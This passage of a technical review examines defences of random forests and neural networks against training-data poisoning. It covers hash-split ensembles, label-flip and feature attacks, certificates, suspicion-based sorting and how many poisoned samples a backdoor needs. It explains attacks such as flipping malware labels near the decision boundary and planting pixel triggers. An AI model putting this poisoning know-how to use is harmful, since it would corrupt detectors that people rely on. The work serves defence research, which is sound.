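### The experiments

All four datasets have two classes, and Anisetti and colleagues removed samples from the larger class until the two were about equal. A model that guesses would therefore be right about half the time.

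| Dataset | Task | Features | Training samples | Test samples | Samples per forest, N = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | harmful or harmless app | 1,000 | 11,607 | 2,901 | 553 |
| Spambase | spam or legitimate email | 57 | 2,901 | 725 | 138 |
| Musk | musk or other molecule | 166 | 1,628 | 406 | 78 |
| Retinopathy | eye disease or none | 19 | 864 | 216 | 41 |

The Android dataset is the closest to the malware company's. Each feature counts how often an app made a particular sequence of three system calls.

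They built the forests with the Java library Weka, following what they call well-known practices and linking to the library's documentation. By default, Weka grows 100 trees with no depth limit, allows leaves with a single sample, and draws as many samples for each tree as there are in the training set. OpenML (2017), a public archive of machine-learning experiments, records the same default number of trees and leaf size for version 3.8.1. The experiments ran on version 3.8, so the trees were most likely fully grown.

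The simulated attacker picks 10% to 35% of the training samples at random and either flips their labels or changes some of their features. The attacker knows nothing about the model and aims only to lower its overall accuracy. Anisetti's team ran each setting five times and averaged the results.

### Random label flips

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the attacker flipped 35% of the labels, compared with the same kind of model trained on clean data.

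| Dataset | Undefended forest | 3 forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | −22.6 | −14.5 | −0.9 |
| Musk | −22.4 | −15.4 | −6.8 |
| Spambase | −17.4 | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Retinopathy | −17.6 | −10.2 | −9.3 |

On the Android data, this attack flips 4,062 labels, and the ensemble of 21 forests loses less than a percentage point. An ensemble of three forests helps on every dataset. Adding more forests mostly reduces the loss, but not steadily. On the retinopathy data, for example, 11 forests lose 5.1 points and 21 forests lose 9.3. Anisetti and colleagues attribute the weaker results on this dataset to its small training set and to the forest's poor accuracy even on clean data. They conclude that an ensemble of forests is "an adequate protection from untargeted label flipping".

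The losses alone could mislead, because each model is compared only with itself. A model that is inaccurate to begin with can lose nothing under attack and still be less accurate than one that loses several points. The next table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Forests | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 1 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 92.2 | 82.8 | 76.3 |
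| | 5 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| | 21 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 96.2 |
| Musk | 1 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 69.5 |
| | 5 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 84.6 | 78.2 |
| | 21 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Spambase | 1 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 88.8 | 84.1 | 77.5 |
| | 5 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 86.3 |
| | 21 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Retinopathy | 1 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 63.9 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
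| | 5 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 63.7 | 63.9 | 58.5 |
| | 21 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 58.3 |

Flipping 10% of the labels in Spambase lowers the undefended forest's accuracy by 3.2 points and raises that of the ensemble of 21 forests by 0.4. The undefended forest is still more accurate, at 91.7% against 90.5%. It is also more accurate on the retinopathy data, at 68.1% against 66.2%. On the other two datasets, the ensemble of 21 forests is ahead by less than a point.

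At 35%, the ensemble outperforms the undefended forest by either measure. With 21 forests, its accuracy is about 20 points higher on the Android data, 12 to 13 points higher on Musk and Spambase, and six points higher on the retinopathy data. Its accuracy on the retinopathy data is still only 58.3%, not much better than guessing.

On clean data, the undefended forest is the most accurate model on all four datasets. On the Android data, using an ensemble of 21 forests lowers accuracy from 98.8% to 97.1%. The number of misclassified apps rises from 34 to 84 out of 2,901, or about two and a half times as many.

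Five forests look like a better compromise. With 10% of the labels flipped, they beat both the undefended forest and the 21 forests on every dataset, and they lose between 0.4 and 2.7 points on clean data. But the differences between ensembles are often small, and the averages are published without any measure of variation between runs. In the retinopathy test set, a single patient's image changes the result by almost half a point. The defender also has to choose the number of forests without knowing how many labels the attacker will flip.

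### Changed features

The attacks on features leave the labels unchanged. Zeroing sets the chosen features to 0. Noising replaces each one with a value typical of the opposite class, and out-of-ranging uses a value the feature can't normally have, such as −1 for a count. In each poisoned sample, the attacker changes between 10% and 35% of the features.

These three attacks had little effect. On average, zeroing lowered the undefended forest's accuracy by 0.2 points, and the other two lowered it by 0.5 points each. The ensembles lost slightly more, between 0.2 and 0.8 points. Increasing the ensemble from three forests to 21 only reduced accuracy, by 2.8 points on average, because each forest had less data to learn from. Anisetti and colleagues accept that their method is redundant against these attacks.

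The attacks were also rather weak. Changing 35% of the features in 35% of the samples alters at most 12% of the values in the dataset. In the Android data, 92% of the values are already zero, so zeroing changes less than 1% of all values. With correct labels and many intact features, the trees can still find good splits.

A forest that withstands random feature changes may still be vulnerable to a planned change. Khan and Abusaqer, for example, added the same white square to every poisoned image and gave each one a wrong label. Anisetti and colleagues left backdoors and other targeted attacks to future work.

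### Computing cost

Training the undefended forest on the Android data took 3.2 seconds, and training an ensemble took at most 2.3. The machine had 16 processor cores and could train several forests at once, each on a small part of the data. These times exclude hashing the data and dealing it out to the forests, which took up to 2.5 seconds more. On the other three datasets, training took less than 0.2 seconds.

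Using an ensemble raised total processor time across all cores from about 25 seconds to at most 45, and memory use from about 1 GB to at most 3.75 GB. Both stayed roughly level as the number of forests grew, because each forest had less data. With 21 forests of 100 trees each, a new file passes through 2,100 trees instead of 100, but Anisetti and colleagues found the overhead of classification negligible.

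For a company that already uses random forests, the loss of accuracy on clean data is a more serious drawback of a small ensemble than the extra computation, which is hardly a reason to avoid one.

### Why the vote helps when every forest contains poison

Anisetti and colleagues attribute the protection to each model training on a smaller fraction of the poisoned samples. But each model also trains on a smaller fraction of the clean ones, so when labels are flipped at random, the proportion of wrong labels stays about the same. Each of the 21 forests gets about 553 samples from the Android dataset, and if the attacker flips 35% of the labels, about 193 of those samples have the wrong label, give or take 11. No forest has noticeably cleaner data than the undefended one, so the improvement must come from something else.

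Smoothing probably explains part of it. A fully grown tree classifies a file by the labels of one or a few nearby training samples. In an undefended forest, about 63% of the trees have drawn any given sample, so the vote rests on a small number of labels. In the ensemble, only one forest in 21 has the nearest sample. The others rely on samples further away, so the vote includes labels from a wider area.

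If every file in an area is malicious but the attacker has flipped 35% of the labels, a prediction based on one label is wrong 35% of the time, a majority of three labels is wrong 28% of the time, and a majority of 21 is wrong 8% of the time. Near the boundary between the classes, however, the wider area needed to collect more labels also includes files of the other class. This may be one reason why the ensembles do worse on clean data, besides their smaller training sets.

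The forests' errors also seem to be less correlated than those of trees in a single forest. Trees in an undefended forest share most of their wrong labels, while forests in the ensemble share none. The results for three forests allow a rough check. Let a be the accuracy of each forest. If the three forests err independently, their majority is right with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 − a).

The accuracy of the individual forests is not published, so the calculation below assumes that each is as accurate as the undefended forest when the same attack flips 35% of labels.

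| Dataset | Undefended forest | 3 forests, if independent | 3 forests, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 76.3% | 85.8% | 84.0% |
| Musk | 69.5% | 77.7% | 75.7% |
| Spambase | 77.5% | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| Retinopathy | 52.3% | 53.5% | 58.6% |

On the first three datasets, the ensemble comes within about three points of what independent errors would give. On the retinopathy data it does better than that, so either the individual forests were more accurate than the undefended one, or the assumption fails in some other way. Chance may also play a part, since the test set has only 216 examples.

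For 21 forests on the Android data, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 99.6%. The measured accuracy is 96.2%, only a little below the ensemble's 97.1% on clean data. The vote seems to remove nearly all the errors that the random flips cause. Most of the remaining errors are probably ones the forests would make anyway, because 553 samples are too few for some kinds of app.

### The missing comparison

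Smoothing and less correlated errors are both possible without a hash function. A single forest with larger leaves would also base each answer on more labels. By Ghosh and colleagues' cautious formula, a leaf whose samples are 90% malicious before the attack needs 160 samples to keep the correct majority with 99% probability when an attacker flips 35% of all labels at random. The Android data could fill many such leaves, but the retinopathy data could fill only five.

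Smaller bootstrap samples might reproduce the rest of the effect. In an ensemble of 21 forests with 100 trees each, a given sample enters about 63 of the 2,100 trees, or 3%. On the Android data, each tree learns from about 350 different samples. A single forest of 2,100 trees would have almost the same figures if each tree drew 3% of the training set. The main remaining difference would be that the ensemble votes first within each forest and then among the forests.

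Anisetti and colleagues did not compare their ensembles with either kind of forest. They tested a single configuration and left tuning the forest's settings to future work. The comparison would take little effort, since the minimum leaf size and the size of the bootstrap sample are each a single option in Weka. The experiments show that 21 forests withstand random flips much better than one forest of fully grown trees, which is about the most sensitive forest one could choose. They don't show that splitting the data works better than changing those two settings.

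With separate training sets, a flipped label can change only one vote, whatever the forests' settings. Larger leaves would not give the same guarantee.

### What 21 forests can guarantee

The published results include no certificates, but the formula for hash splits gives an upper limit on how many label flips a vote is guaranteed to withstand. Even for a unanimous vote, that number is only ten with 21 forests and one with three.

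Ten flips are 0.09% of the Android training set, while the mildest attack in the experiments flipped 10%, or 1,161 labels. On the retinopathy data, ten flips are 1.2% of the training set, and the mildest attack flipped 86 labels. Therefore, no prediction in these experiments was certified against the attack the ensemble faced. To guarantee that 1,161 flips could not overturn even a unanimous vote, the defender would need at least 2,323 forests, each trained on about five apps.

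This is consistent with the high accuracy under attack. The certificate covers the worst case, whereas random flips are spread over all the forests and all kinds of file, so few of them affect the vote on any one file.

The guarantee is more useful against small attacks on one file, where a single wrong label can cause an undefended forest to misclassify it. If an attacker can only flip labels and 21 forests vote unanimously on a file, one flip could at worst change the vote to 20 to 1.

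Certified accuracy would show how many files have this protection. It could be calculated from the 21 votes on each test file, without further training. The ensemble's accuracy on the Android data suggests that many of the votes on clean data are nearly unanimous, but doesn't prove it, because a correct vote of 11 to 10 counts the same as a unanimous one.

As with any hash split, selecting features from untrusted data could undermine the guarantee. Anisetti and colleagues reduced the Android data from 25,802 features to the 1,000 with the highest information gain, a measure that depends on the labels. In their experiments, they poisoned the dataset after preparing it. If an attacker poisoned the data before feature selection, one flipped label might change which feature ranked 1,000th, and that could change every forest.

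### How dealing affects the guarantee

The extra step of dealing samples out also affects what one can prove. The following analysis is deduced from the algorithm, which Anisetti and colleagues tested only by experiment. The table shows one group of six samples, which the program deals out to three forests in order from A to F.

| Change to the group | Forest 1 | Forest 2 | Forest 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
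| None | A, D | B, E | C, F |
| Label of B flipped | A, D | B (flipped), E | C, F |
| X inserted before A | X, C, F | A, D | B, E |
| A deleted | B, E | C, F | D |
| X added after F | A, D, X | B, E | C, F |

Flipping a sample's label affects only one forest, because the hash depends only on the features and the sample stays in the same group. The sample also keeps its place in that group as long as the order doesn't depend on the labels. The guarantee for label flips therefore holds, as it does in Levine and Feizi's label-flipping version.

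Insertions and deletions are different because they can move other samples between forests. When an attacker inserts X before A, every later sample in the group moves to the next forest, which changes the training data of all three forests. Levine and Feizi's proof requires a sample's place to depend on that sample alone, which is no longer true here. Since one insertion can change all the training sets, the proof can't rule out that it changes all the votes, so even a unanimous vote has no certificate.

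With 21 forests, an insertion at the front of one Android group would replace about 26 of the 553 samples in each forest. If the program continued dealing from one group to the next without starting again at the first forest, the training sets would be as equal as possible, but the insertion would also move every sample in the later groups.

The last row of the table shows a harmless case, in which the new sample comes at the end and reaches only one forest. The malware company can't count on this, because its customers submit files throughout the month and poisoned files arrive between honest ones. The guarantee is supposed to compare the company's collection with the one it would have had without the poisoned files, and removing them would shift the honest files that came after.

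Shifting clean samples from one forest to another probably does little harm on average, and the attacks on features provide some evidence for this. A sample with changed features has a new hash, so it usually moves to another group and shifts the samples behind it in both the old group and the new one. With 10% or more of the samples altered, most of the forests must have received quite different training data, yet accuracy changed by only about half a point. But average accuracy over a test set doesn't show whether an attacker could use the shifts to change the answer for one particular file.

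Assigning training points to the forests in turn also makes attacks with exact copies easier. A plain hash split sends every copy of a point to the same model, but Anisetti and colleagues' scheme sends them to different forests. Eleven mislabelled copies in a row would reach 11 of the 21 forests, enough for a majority.

A defender who wants a guarantee against insertions and deletions can leave out the dealing and train one forest on each group, as in the original hash split. The training sets would then differ slightly in size. On the retinopathy data, some forests would have fewer than 35 samples and others more than 47, while on the Android data the difference would hardly matter.

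## Attackers who choose their samples, and sorting samples by suspicion

Small ensembles of forests withstand random label flips well because the wrong labels are scattered, but an attacker who chooses the flips can concentrate them in one region. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) tested small ensembles against two such attacks in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*. All five researchers had also worked on the experiments with random flips, and they used their earlier hash-based ensemble as the baseline.

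### Flipping the positives that look negative

The attacker wants the model to miss members of one class, such as malware, and so flips labels only from "malicious" to "benign". The damage shows up in recall, the share of positive samples that the model finds. In the notation of the F1 score,

recall = TP / (TP + FN).

The attacker knows the whole training set but not the type of model, and does not adapt to any defence. Both attacks therefore choose their samples with a simple stand-in model:

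- The boundary attack trains a linear support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary, and flips the positives closest to that boundary.
- The clustering attack divides the data into two clusters and flips the positives closest to the centre of the cluster that represents the negative class.

In the malware company's collection, an attacker using either method would pick malicious files that already look almost benign. Finding these files takes far less computation than Timber, which regrows trees to find the most damaging label flips.

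Bena and colleagues used balanced versions of Spambase, with 2,719 training samples, and Musk2, with 1,525. The attacker could poison between 2% and 11% of the training set. Since the attacker flips only positives, a budget of 11% covers about 22% of them. According to Bena (2025), in *New Paper Accepted*, a post on his website, the undefended model and the base models were all single decision trees, so the experiments do not include a random forest.

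On clean data, the single tree had a recall of 0.941 on Musk2 and 0.918 on Spambase. Under attack, its recall averaged 0.785 over both datasets, both attacks and all budgets, falling from 0.883 with 2% of the labels flipped to 0.70 with 11%. Precision, the share of the tree's alarms that are correct, stayed at about 0.92, because the flips make the tree raise fewer alarms rather than more false ones.

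Recall drops by roughly the share of positives that the attacker flips. At a budget of 2%, the attacker flips 4% of the positives and recall drops by about five percentage points. At 11%, the attacker flips 22% and recall drops by 23 points. A tree that copies the labels of nearby training samples would probably lose about as much if the attacker picked the same number of positives at random, although Bena and colleagues did not test this. The choice of samples matters more once several trees vote.

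On Spambase, the hash-based ensemble raised average recall by only 0.014 over the single tree, which is about six more of the 457 positive emails in the test set. By contrast, an ensemble of 21 forests had lost no accuracy when 35% of the labels in the same dataset were flipped at random.

Hashing cannot break up a concentrated attack, because a sample's hash has nothing to do with where the sample lies in feature space. Suppose a region near the boundary holds 210 malicious files and the attacker flips the labels of 150 of them. Each of 21 trees then gets about ten files from this region, about seven of them with the wrong label. Most of the trees learn the same wrong answer, so the majority vote is wrong too. If the attacker scattered the 150 flips over 1,000 malicious files, only about 15% of the labels in each region would be wrong, and most trees would vote correctly.

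### If the defender knew which samples were poisoned

Bena and colleagues also built ensembles with perfect knowledge of which labels the attacker had flipped, to see how much a better split could achieve. One version spread the flipped samples evenly across all the trees. Another sent them all to one tree and distributed the rest. They also trained a single tree after deleting the flipped samples. The table gives average recall.

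| Model | Spambase | Musk2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree, known poison deleted | 0.874 | 0.841 |
| Ensemble, known poison sent to one tree | 0.845 | 0.722 |
| Ensemble, known poison spread evenly | 0.816 | 0.722 |
| Single tree, no defence | 0.804 | 0.793 |

The undefended tree scores slightly higher here than the 0.785 above, apparently because these averages include the unpoisoned training sets.

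On Spambase, spreading the known poison evenly gives almost the same recall as the hash-based ensemble, which has no information about the poison. This makes sense, because hashing also spreads the poison about evenly. (The paper's discussion gives 0.713 for this version instead of 0.816, probably by mistake.)

Sending the poisoned samples to one tree works better because it limits the attacker to one vote. If that tree receives only flipped samples, all its training labels are negative, so it votes "negative" on every email. Every positive email then has one vote against it, which matters most when there are only three trees. With more than three trees, average recall was 0.854.

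Deleting the poison did even better, because the flipped samples then have no influence and the single tree can learn from all the clean data. With only two classes, a defender who knew which labels were wrong could also flip them back and restore the original training set.

On Musk2, both ensembles did worse than the undefended tree, even with perfect knowledge of the poison. Bena and colleagues plotted the data in two dimensions and found roughly three clusters. The clustering attack hit one of them and the boundary attack hit two. Removing the flipped samples from most of the training sets leaves those trees with few positives from the affected regions, so they cannot learn to recognise positives there. On Spambase, the poisoned samples were spread fairly evenly over the data, so removing them left no such gaps.

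The small size of Musk2 adds to the problem. In the largest ensemble, with 33 trees, each tree gets about 46 samples with 166 features, compared with about 82 samples with 57 features on Spambase. The Musk2 samples are also different shapes of only 141 molecules, so they probably vary less than the same number of samples from separate molecules would. Bena and colleagues ran the rest of their comparisons on Spambase alone.

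### Three indicators of suspicion

A real defender has to guess which samples are poisoned. The proposed method does this in four steps:

1. It calculates three indicators for each training sample. The first is the distance to the boundary of a linear support vector machine, where closer is more suspicious. The second uses the 50 nearest samples in the same cluster, and is more suspicious if those with the same label are far away and those with the other label are close. The third makes a similar comparison with the centres of the two classes.
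2. It turns each indicator into a 1 for "suspicious" or a 0, using fixed thresholds.
3. It combines the three results into a score. One version counts the ones, so the score runs from 0 to 3. The other gives a score of 1 if any indicator is 1, and 0 otherwise.
4. It assigns the samples to the trees. One version deals out the samples with each score evenly. The other sends all the samples with the highest score to one tree and deals out the rest.

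The trees then vote as usual. The method keeps every sample because Bena and colleagues wanted to avoid deleting clean samples by mistake.

The next table compares each version with the single tree on Spambase. Sending known poison to one tree produces a gain, and the last column shows how much of that gain each method achieved.

| Method | Average change in recall | Share of the gain with known poison |
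|---|---|---|
| Count, most suspicious samples to one tree | +0.020 | 48% |
| Hash-based ensemble | +0.014 | 33% |
| Count, spread evenly | +0.013 | 31% |
| Any indicator, spread evenly | +0.011 | 26% |
| Any indicator, suspicious samples to one tree | −0.468 | none |

The best version beats the hash-based ensemble by 0.006, which is fewer than three of the 457 positive emails. All the results come from a single split of the emails into training and test data, so a difference this small might not appear with another split.

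The worst version has a recall of about 0.34. The paper gives no reason, but the looser rule probably marks a large share of the positives as suspicious. Sending them all to one tree would leave the other trees with too few positives to learn from. Counting the indicators avoids this because it isolates only the samples with the highest score.

Sorting is most useful to a defender who expects a fairly large attack. Excluding the failed version, the sorted ensembles had lower recall than the single tree at budgets of up to 5%, by 0.005 on average. At 6% and above, their recall was 0.031 higher on average, and the best version gained 0.047. The published figures imply a gain of about 0.027 for the hash-based ensemble at these larger budgets.

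Even the best version had an average recall of about 0.824, well below the 0.874 that a single tree reached without the poison. Bena and colleagues did not try deleting the samples that their indicators marked as suspicious, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain depends on having an ensemble.

The extra computation is modest. The full procedure took about six seconds on average for datasets of 2,500 to 20,000 samples, while training a single tree took less than a tenth of a second. Finding clusters and neighbours took most of the time, and the number of trees had almost no effect on the total.

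### Thresholds that depend on the attack

Bena and colleagues set the thresholds separately for each attack. For the third indicator, a sample was suspicious under the boundary attack if one of its values was at most 0.175 and the other at least 0.82. Under the clustering attack, the values had to lie between 0.18 and 0.40. The two rules do not overlap, so the malware company would need to know which attack it faced before choosing between them. Bena and colleagues assume that a defender knows a set of possible attacks, but not whether any of them has taken place.

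The indicators also closely resemble the attacks. The boundary attack picks samples by their distance from the boundary of a linear support vector machine, and the first indicator measures the same distance, though on poisoned data. The clustering attack and the third indicator both use distances to cluster centres. This similarity gives the defender an advantage that may disappear against an attacker who picks samples some other way.

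An attacker who knew the method could also try to avoid it. In the best version, a poisoned sample goes to the isolated tree only if it has the highest score. If some samples trigger all three indicators, the attacker can choose flips that trigger at most two, perhaps by picking positives a little further from the boundary, and the ensemble will distribute these among all the trees. Such flips may do less damage, but the experiments do not include them.

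Research on other kinds of data also suggests caution. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, describes tests of five criteria for picking out clean images in CIFAR-10. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. Such methods also tend to discard a lot of clean data, which supports Bena and colleagues' decision not to delete anything. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), says that most defences applied during training are still largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and stealthy backdoors, because the poisoned samples look statistically normal.

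### Keeping risky samples apart

Mauri, Apolloni and Damiani (2023), in *Robust ML model ensembles via risk-driven anti-clustering of training data*, spread risky samples over as many base models as possible instead of isolating them. They reason that if an attacker flips the label of one sample near the decision boundary, the samples closest to it should be in other models' training sets, so that those models can classify that part of the data correctly and outvote the poisoned one.

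The method first gives each sample a risk level. It trains a linear support vector machine and gives the highest level to its support vectors, the samples that determine its boundary. It then removes these samples, retrains and gives the new support vectors the next level down. After ten rounds, the remaining samples get level 0.

Next, it splits the data into parts of equal size that are each as varied as possible. For two samples i and j, it calculates an adjusted distance,

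d(i, j) = ‖i − j‖ / max(rᵢ, rⱼ),

where ‖i − j‖ is the ordinary distance and r is a measure of risk that depends on the level. Starting from a random split, the program swaps samples between parts whenever this increases the total adjusted distance within the parts. Suppose two files are a distance of 6 apart. If both have a risk of 1, the adjusted distance is 6, but if one has a risk of 3, it is only 2. Keeping the second pair together adds less to the total, so the program is more likely to separate it.

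Mauri and colleagues tested this on the MNIST ones and sevens, with 13,007 training images and 15 neural networks. The attacker flipped labels only from one to seven, starting mostly with risky images. They used a random split in place of hashing. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Labels flipped, share of the training set | Single network | Random split | Split by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
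| None | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| 3.3% (431) | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 10% (1,301) | 96.4% | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| 20% (2,601) | 95.2% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| 25% (3,252) | 85.7% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| 30% (3,902) | 57.3% | 59.1% | 53.6% |

The split by risk scores 0.7 points lower on clean data, but its score does not drop with up to 10% of the labels flipped. Its lead at 25% is small compared with the variation between runs. At 30%, more than half of the ones have the wrong label, so it is not surprising that every model fails.

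The larger attacks were less selective. Only 527 images of the digit 1 had a risk level above 0, so at a budget of 10% the attacker had to pick the other 774 at random from the remaining images of that digit. The clearest test of chosen flips is therefore the attack with 431 flips, because every image it flipped had a risk level above 0. In that attack, splitting by risk beat splitting at random by 0.3 points.

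The second experiment used an ensemble of five networks and 4,465 recordings of program behaviour, 1,465 of them from malware. Each recording counts the events a program caused in half a second. The attacker relabelled malware as benign. The single network's accuracy fell from about 82% on clean data to below 70% with 15% of the labels flipped. The random split worked well against small attacks, but the split by risk was consistently better at budgets above 10%.

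Mauri and colleagues report accuracy but not recall, so the malware company can't tell from these results how much malware each ensemble missed. About two thirds of the recordings are benign, so a detector that never raised an alarm would still have an accuracy of about two thirds.

The attacker and the defender in these experiments also rank samples by the same method, which makes it easier for the defender to guard the samples the attacker targets. Mauri and colleagues note that defences based on outliers have failed against attackers who adapt to them, but they did not test such an attacker.

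On Spambase, Bena and colleagues got better results from isolating risky samples than from spreading them when they knew which samples were poisoned, and slightly better results when they had to guess. However, they spread samples only by score, without separating close neighbours as Mauri and colleagues do, and the two studies used different base models and datasets. Bena and colleagues' results therefore do not settle which approach is better.

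### Why sorting loses the certificate

Levine and Feizi can prove their guarantee because the part of the training data each sample goes into depends only on that sample. Sorting by suspicion breaks this condition, even if the attacker can only flip labels, because the support vector machine, the neighbours and the class centres all depend on the labels of other samples. One flip can move the boundary slightly and push some clean files across a threshold. The program deals files out in turn, so this can also shift other files between trees, as an insertion does in Anisetti and colleagues' ensembles. As a result, even a unanimous vote has no certificate.

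The split by risk has the same weakness. On clean data, the average vote margin was 14.9 out of 15, so most votes were unanimous. If Mauri and colleagues had split the images by a fixed rule that ignored the labels, each unanimous vote would certainly survive seven flips. With their method, one flip can change the risk levels and therefore the swaps.

They report a "certified accuracy", but they use the term for the share of test samples whose predicted label stays the same after their own attack. On the malware data with 20% of the labels flipped, it was 90% for the split by risk, 82% for the random split and 77% for the single network. These figures were measured against only one attack, and a prediction that stays the same may have been wrong from the start.

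Levine and Feizi's special ensemble for telling ones from sevens is proven to keep its accuracy of 95.5% after any 5,952 label flips, while the split by risk fell to 53.6% accuracy after 3,902. With few or no flips, the split by risk is more accurate, at about 99%. Most security data would not separate as easily as these digits, so the proof would probably not carry over.

A defender could probably combine sorting with a certificate by using a separate set of trusted files. Gosch and colleagues' condition allows a sample's part to depend on data known to be clean. The company could calculate the boundary, class centres and thresholds from files its analysts had verified, and then assign files with a hash function instead of dealing them out in turn. Other customers' files would no longer affect where a file goes. A flipped label could still change the file's own score and move it to another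 part, so each flip would count as one deletion and one insertion.

Such a collection of verified clean samples might need to be large. *SAGE* lists defences that compare training data with between 100 and 10,000 of them. For one of these defences, accuracy and F1 fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrank from 20% of the training data towards 0.5%.

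## How many base models the data can support

A hash-based ensemble with more base models can guarantee its predictions against more poison, but each model then has less data to learn from. The Android dataset in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* has 11,607 training samples. If a hash of the features splits it into equal parts, a unanimous vote is certain to survive the following numbers of label flips:

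| Base models | Samples per model | Flips survived by a unanimous vote | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,869 | 1 | 0.009% |
| 21 | 553 | 10 | 0.09% |
| 201 | 58 | 100 | 0.9% |

However, models trained on 58 samples will often disagree. With two classes and N models, the prediction survives about N × (a − ½) flipped votes, where a is the fraction of models that vote correctly. If only 55% of the 201 models classify a file correctly, the vote is 111 to 90 and survives ten flips, the same number as a unanimous vote of 21 models. Adding models helps only as long as N grows faster than a − ½ shrinks. With 21 forests, accuracy on these data had already fallen from 98.8% to 97.1%.

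Margins can shrink quickly as the data is split among more base models. When Levine and Feizi split the traffic signs into 100 parts instead of 50, the average accuracy of the base models dropped from 74% to 36%, and the attack size that half the test images survived fell to a fifth of what it was with 50 parts.

Wang and Feizi suggest a quick way to estimate how many models a dataset can support. The defender finds how many samples one model needs to reach an acceptable accuracy, then divides the size of the dataset by that number. If the malware company finds that a forest trained on 400 of its 2,000 files is accurate enough, its dataset can support five forests. The company only has to train a few small forests to find out.

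The estimate assumes that the vote is not much more accurate than the individual models. This was roughly true on the shrunken ImageNet, where voting raised accuracy from 32.9% to 35.9% with three parts and from 10.9% to 18.3% with 16. On MNIST, the vote was far more accurate than the models, so the estimate can be too cautious when wrong votes are spread across many classes.

An easier task also supports more models. Wang and Feizi counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top 100 of 1,000 classes. By this measure, splitting the data into 16 parts lowered accuracy from 97% to 83%, a much smaller drop than when only the top class counted.

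Computing time was less of a constraint. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of parts grew, and trained all 16 in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network. But classifying images with the 16 networks took about six to eight times as long as with the single network.

### The dose

Call the number of poisoned samples needed to change one base model's vote on a given input the dose. The certificate assumes a dose of one, but real doses may be higher. With separate parts, two classes, an odd number of models and every vote correct, the attacker has to turn (N + 1)/2 models. An attacker who can steer poisoned samples into chosen parts therefore needs

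dose × (N + 1)/2

samples. With a dose of five and 21 models, that is 55. Every model that is already wrong saves the attacker one dose, so if two of the 21 misclassify the file on clean data, 45 samples are enough. Doses also differ between models, and an attacker would start with the models that are easiest to turn.

Whether splitting the data helps depends on how the dose, the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a model, changes as the parts get smaller. Suppose the dose is 42 for a model trained on all 11,607 Android samples. The table compares a dose that stays at 42 with one that shrinks in proportion to the size of the part.

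| Base models | Attacker's cost, constant dose | Dose, if proportional | Attacker's cost, proportional dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 84 | 14 | 28 |
| 21 | 462 | 2 | 22 |
| 201 | 4,242 | 1 | 101 |

With a constant dose, an attacker needs 11 times as many poisoned samples against 21 models as against one. With a proportional dose, the attacker needs just over half as many as against one model, because only 11 of the 21 parts have to be poisoned. The number rises again with 201 models because the dose cannot fall below one sample. From there on, the attacker needs exactly the minimum number of poisoned samples that the certificate guarantees.

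Real doses probably lie between these extremes. If the dose shrank with the square root of the part's size, it would be about ten for 21 models, and the attack would need 110 poisoned samples. The dose is unlikely to stay at 42 when each part has only 58 samples, because the poison would then make up a large share of the training data.

If the attacker can't choose which parts the poisoned samples land in, the samples spread about equally across all of them. Getting the full dose into most parts then takes nearly N times the dose in total. When the dose is large, that is almost twice what an attacker who can aim needs. If the dose is proportional to the size of the part, the total is about the same as for a single model, so splitting neither helps nor hurts.

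### Doses in experiments

Alparslan's attack on random forests with default settings nearly always needed only one poisoned sample. A forest trained on less data can't need fewer than that, so splitting the data among 21 forests and taking a majority vote would raise the number of poisoned samples needed from one to 11.

In a forest with larger leaves, the number of label flips needed to change a leaf's majority depends on how the defender sets the minimum leaf size. If the minimum is a fixed number of samples, the number of flips should stay roughly the same when the forest has less data, because each leaf covers a wider range of files. If it is a percentage of the forest's training set, fewer flips are needed when that set is smaller. Experiments on forests do not seem to have measured this.

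For neural networks, Wang and Feizi's backdoor tests on ImageNet provide direct evidence. They tried a single black pixel as a trigger, as well as the large black square. They altered randomly chosen training images, so each part received about the same number of altered images. The table orders some of their results by that number.

| Parts | Images per part | Altered images per part | Test images with the trigger assigned to the target class |
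|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80,000 | 240 | 2% |
| 1 | 1,281,000 | 384 | 0.5% |
| 9 | 142,000 | 427 | 17% |
| 3 | 427,000 | 427 | 15% |
| 7 | 183,000 | 549 | 29% |
| 4 | 320,000 | 961 | 67% |
| 1 | 1,281,000 | 1,281 | 67% |
| 3 | 427,000 | 1,281 | 75% |

Parts with 427 altered images gave almost the same result whether they held 142,000 images or 427,000, so the dose for this trigger was nearly constant regardless of the part's size. The attacker needed 1,281 altered images to have two thirds of the test images assigned to the target class by a single network, and three times as many when the data was split into four parts.

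The number of altered images needed per network fell much more for the large square. The attack succeeded on 85% of test images with 64 altered images in the training data of a single network, and on 84% with eight in each of 16 parts. Splitting the data into 16 parts therefore only doubled the total, from 64 to 128. A network can probably learn to detect a large square from few examples, while a single pixel is hard to learn from a few hundred.

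Wang and Feizi call it "poisoning overfitting" when an attack becomes less successful as the training set shrinks, even though the poisoned percentage stays the same. The number of poisoned samples the attack needs then shrinks more slowly than the part of the data each base model trains on. They consider this the main reason splitting the data helps against attacks larger than the certificate covers.

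### Backdoors in language models

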